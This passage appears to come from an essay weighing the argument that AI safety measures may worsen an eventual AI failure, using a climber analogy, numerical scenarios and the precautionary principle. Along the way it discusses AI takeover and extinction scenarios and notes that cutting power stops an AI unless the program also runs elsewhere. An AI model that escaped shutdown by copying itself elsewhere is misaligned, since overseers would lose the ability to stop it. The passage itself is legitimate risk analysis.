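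**Mitigation** means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net does under a climber, and so rejects the second premise. Proponents of the argument reply that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, just as ripples in a pond are easy to make and very hard to remove. Mitigation can also backfire if it makes the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the AI's power. A failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure at power 5 or 15 does 125 on average. The proponents accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the cliff, can both prevent a fall and soften it, and that these could be a great idea.

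On **holism**, we look beyond the first failure. In one version, people might learn from that failure. In another, AI might do enough good beforehand to make up for it. A third version uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, his first successful attack will be fifteen times as deadly, but we should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the case of AI is less clear, because preventing small disasters might attract investment and so bring the final one sooner.

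### Does the first failure end the climb?

The village example exposes the main weakness of the argument. (The paper says that holism challenges the third premise, but saving the village really does make the first attack larger. What the example undermines is the second premise, which judges the future by the first failure.)

A climber's fall ends the climb, but AI companies would probably continue after a failure that killed 10,000 people. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year for a century, and each failure does damage equal to its power at the time. With a failure every year, the total damage is 5,050. If safety measures reduce this to one failure every ten years, the first failure is ten times as bad, but the total is 550. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That would be right if developers had to start over after each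 failure, but they would keep most of what they had learned.

A small disaster could help prevent a larger one if it made people stop AI research. *AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city is spared, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040.

Suppose the early disaster would kill 10,000 people and the later one a million. If the early disaster lowered the chance of the later one by 5 percentage points, it would save 50,000 lives on average, five times as many as it killed. But safety research may also lower the chance of the later disaster. If it lowers that chance by more than 4 points, preventing the early disaster is better, because the 10,000 lives saved by preventing it are equivalent to one more point. The choice therefore depends on how much safety research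 and a shocking accident would each lower the chance of the later disaster, which the climber example doesn't show.

Goldstein and his co-authors recommend "accident leveraging", or preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban. In their reply to critics, they stress that this doesn't mean causing accidents. They also doubt that job losses from AI would produce a lasting ban, as some have hoped, because past unrest over automation has usually only delayed it. One exception is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol.

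### Is failure certain?

The first premise is most believable if "failure" means 10,000 deaths. Even at a 1% chance per year, such an event would be almost certain within 1,000 years. But it probably wouldn't end AI development. An AI that killed everyone would, but nobody can be certain that this will happen. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, noting that a superintelligence might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. The argument therefore lacks an example of an AI failure that is both certain and final, as the climber's fall is.

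*AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by two of the same philosophers, also falls well short of certainty. Its estimates of the probability of destruction run from 0.01% to about 81%, depending on how likely each way of surviving is. Svarc argued in response that AIs with goals that conflict with ours need not destroy us, just as countries with conflicting goals often coexist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that their arguments show only that we should assign a substantial probability to alignment failing. They added that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence.

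Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty and criticises simple models that multiply the chances of several safety layers failing. He argues that, because the layers are connected, someone with no idea how reliable they are should put the chance of destruction higher than such a model first suggests. This is a reason to worry more, but someone that uncertain about the layers can't be sure they will all fail.

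Even if failure isn't certain, a safety measure can still do more harm than good. Suppose a failure would end AI development, and would kill 10,000 people if it happened now but a million if a safety measure delayed it. The measure saves lives on average only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the later failure would kill only twice as many people as the earlier one, the chance needs to be more than 50%. The required chance therefore depends on how fast the potential damage grows.

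The harm from an AI failure can't grow forever if the worst outcome is that everyone dies. Similarly, once a climber is so high that any fall would kill her, using chalk to improve her grip can't make a fall worse, and it gives her more time to live. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this, but doubt that there is a maximum level of harm from AI, since it could torture people as well as kill them. Their simple comparison also leaves out the value of the time gained. If a safety measure delayed an inevitable failure by a million years, and the population stayed at about eight billion, around a hundred trillion people could live full lives in the meantime.

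The perfection barrier doesn't establish certainty either. It applies Aristotle's point about archery to AI, and likewise assumes that safety is a small target. To hit a target with a tenth of the area equally often, a dart player has to make her typical error about 3.2 times smaller. How much practice that takes is an empirical question. Flying became almost 40 times safer in about fifty years. Some safety measures also need little precision. For example, cutting the power stops a computer however clumsily it's done, if the program isn't also running elsewhere.

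When the abstract of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper appeared on an AI safety forum, one reader said his own alignment proposals were vulnerable to the criticism. Another wrote that the argument seemed to assume its conclusion, and that it overlooked the main measure some safety advocates want, which is stopping AI development. But the paper lists banning some AI research among its possible implications, so its argument is better understood as a warning about measures that let development continue.

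### Precautions can fail too

Precautions also create new ways for things to go wrong. A government could use the panopticon to crush its opponents, and Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Leaving the system switched off wouldn't remove the danger, because a later government could switch it on. Bunkers might make leaders more willing to risk a war, much as Sagan feared that extra guards would make managers careless.

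Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, but brings a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 6%, so surveillance is still safer than doing nothing. But if the risk of tyranny were above about 9%, surveillance would be more dangerous. Someone who considers only the risk that a precaution is meant to reduce will always favour the precaution.

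One version of the precautionary principle tells decision-makers to avoid any policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. If building AI, banning it and putting everyone under surveillance all carry such a likelihood, the principle forbids all three. It also forbids doing nothing, since pandemics and nuclear weapons would remain. A demand for guaranteed safety is stricter still, so it also rules out every option and can't help anyone choose between them.

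Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the principle would still require a ban on AI development at some point. Each year's progress may add too little danger to cause alarm, but the total could eventually pass any reasonable limit. The principle alone doesn't justify this conclusion, which also depends on how the dangers of continued development compare with those of a ban.

When the probabilities are this uncertain, there is good reason to prefer reversible precautions. A ban that expires after five years unless governments renew it does limited damage if it is a mistake, whereas people may never be able to dismantle a worldwide surveillance system. But putting off a decision isn't always reversible. As Cappelen and colleagues point out, the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to ban.
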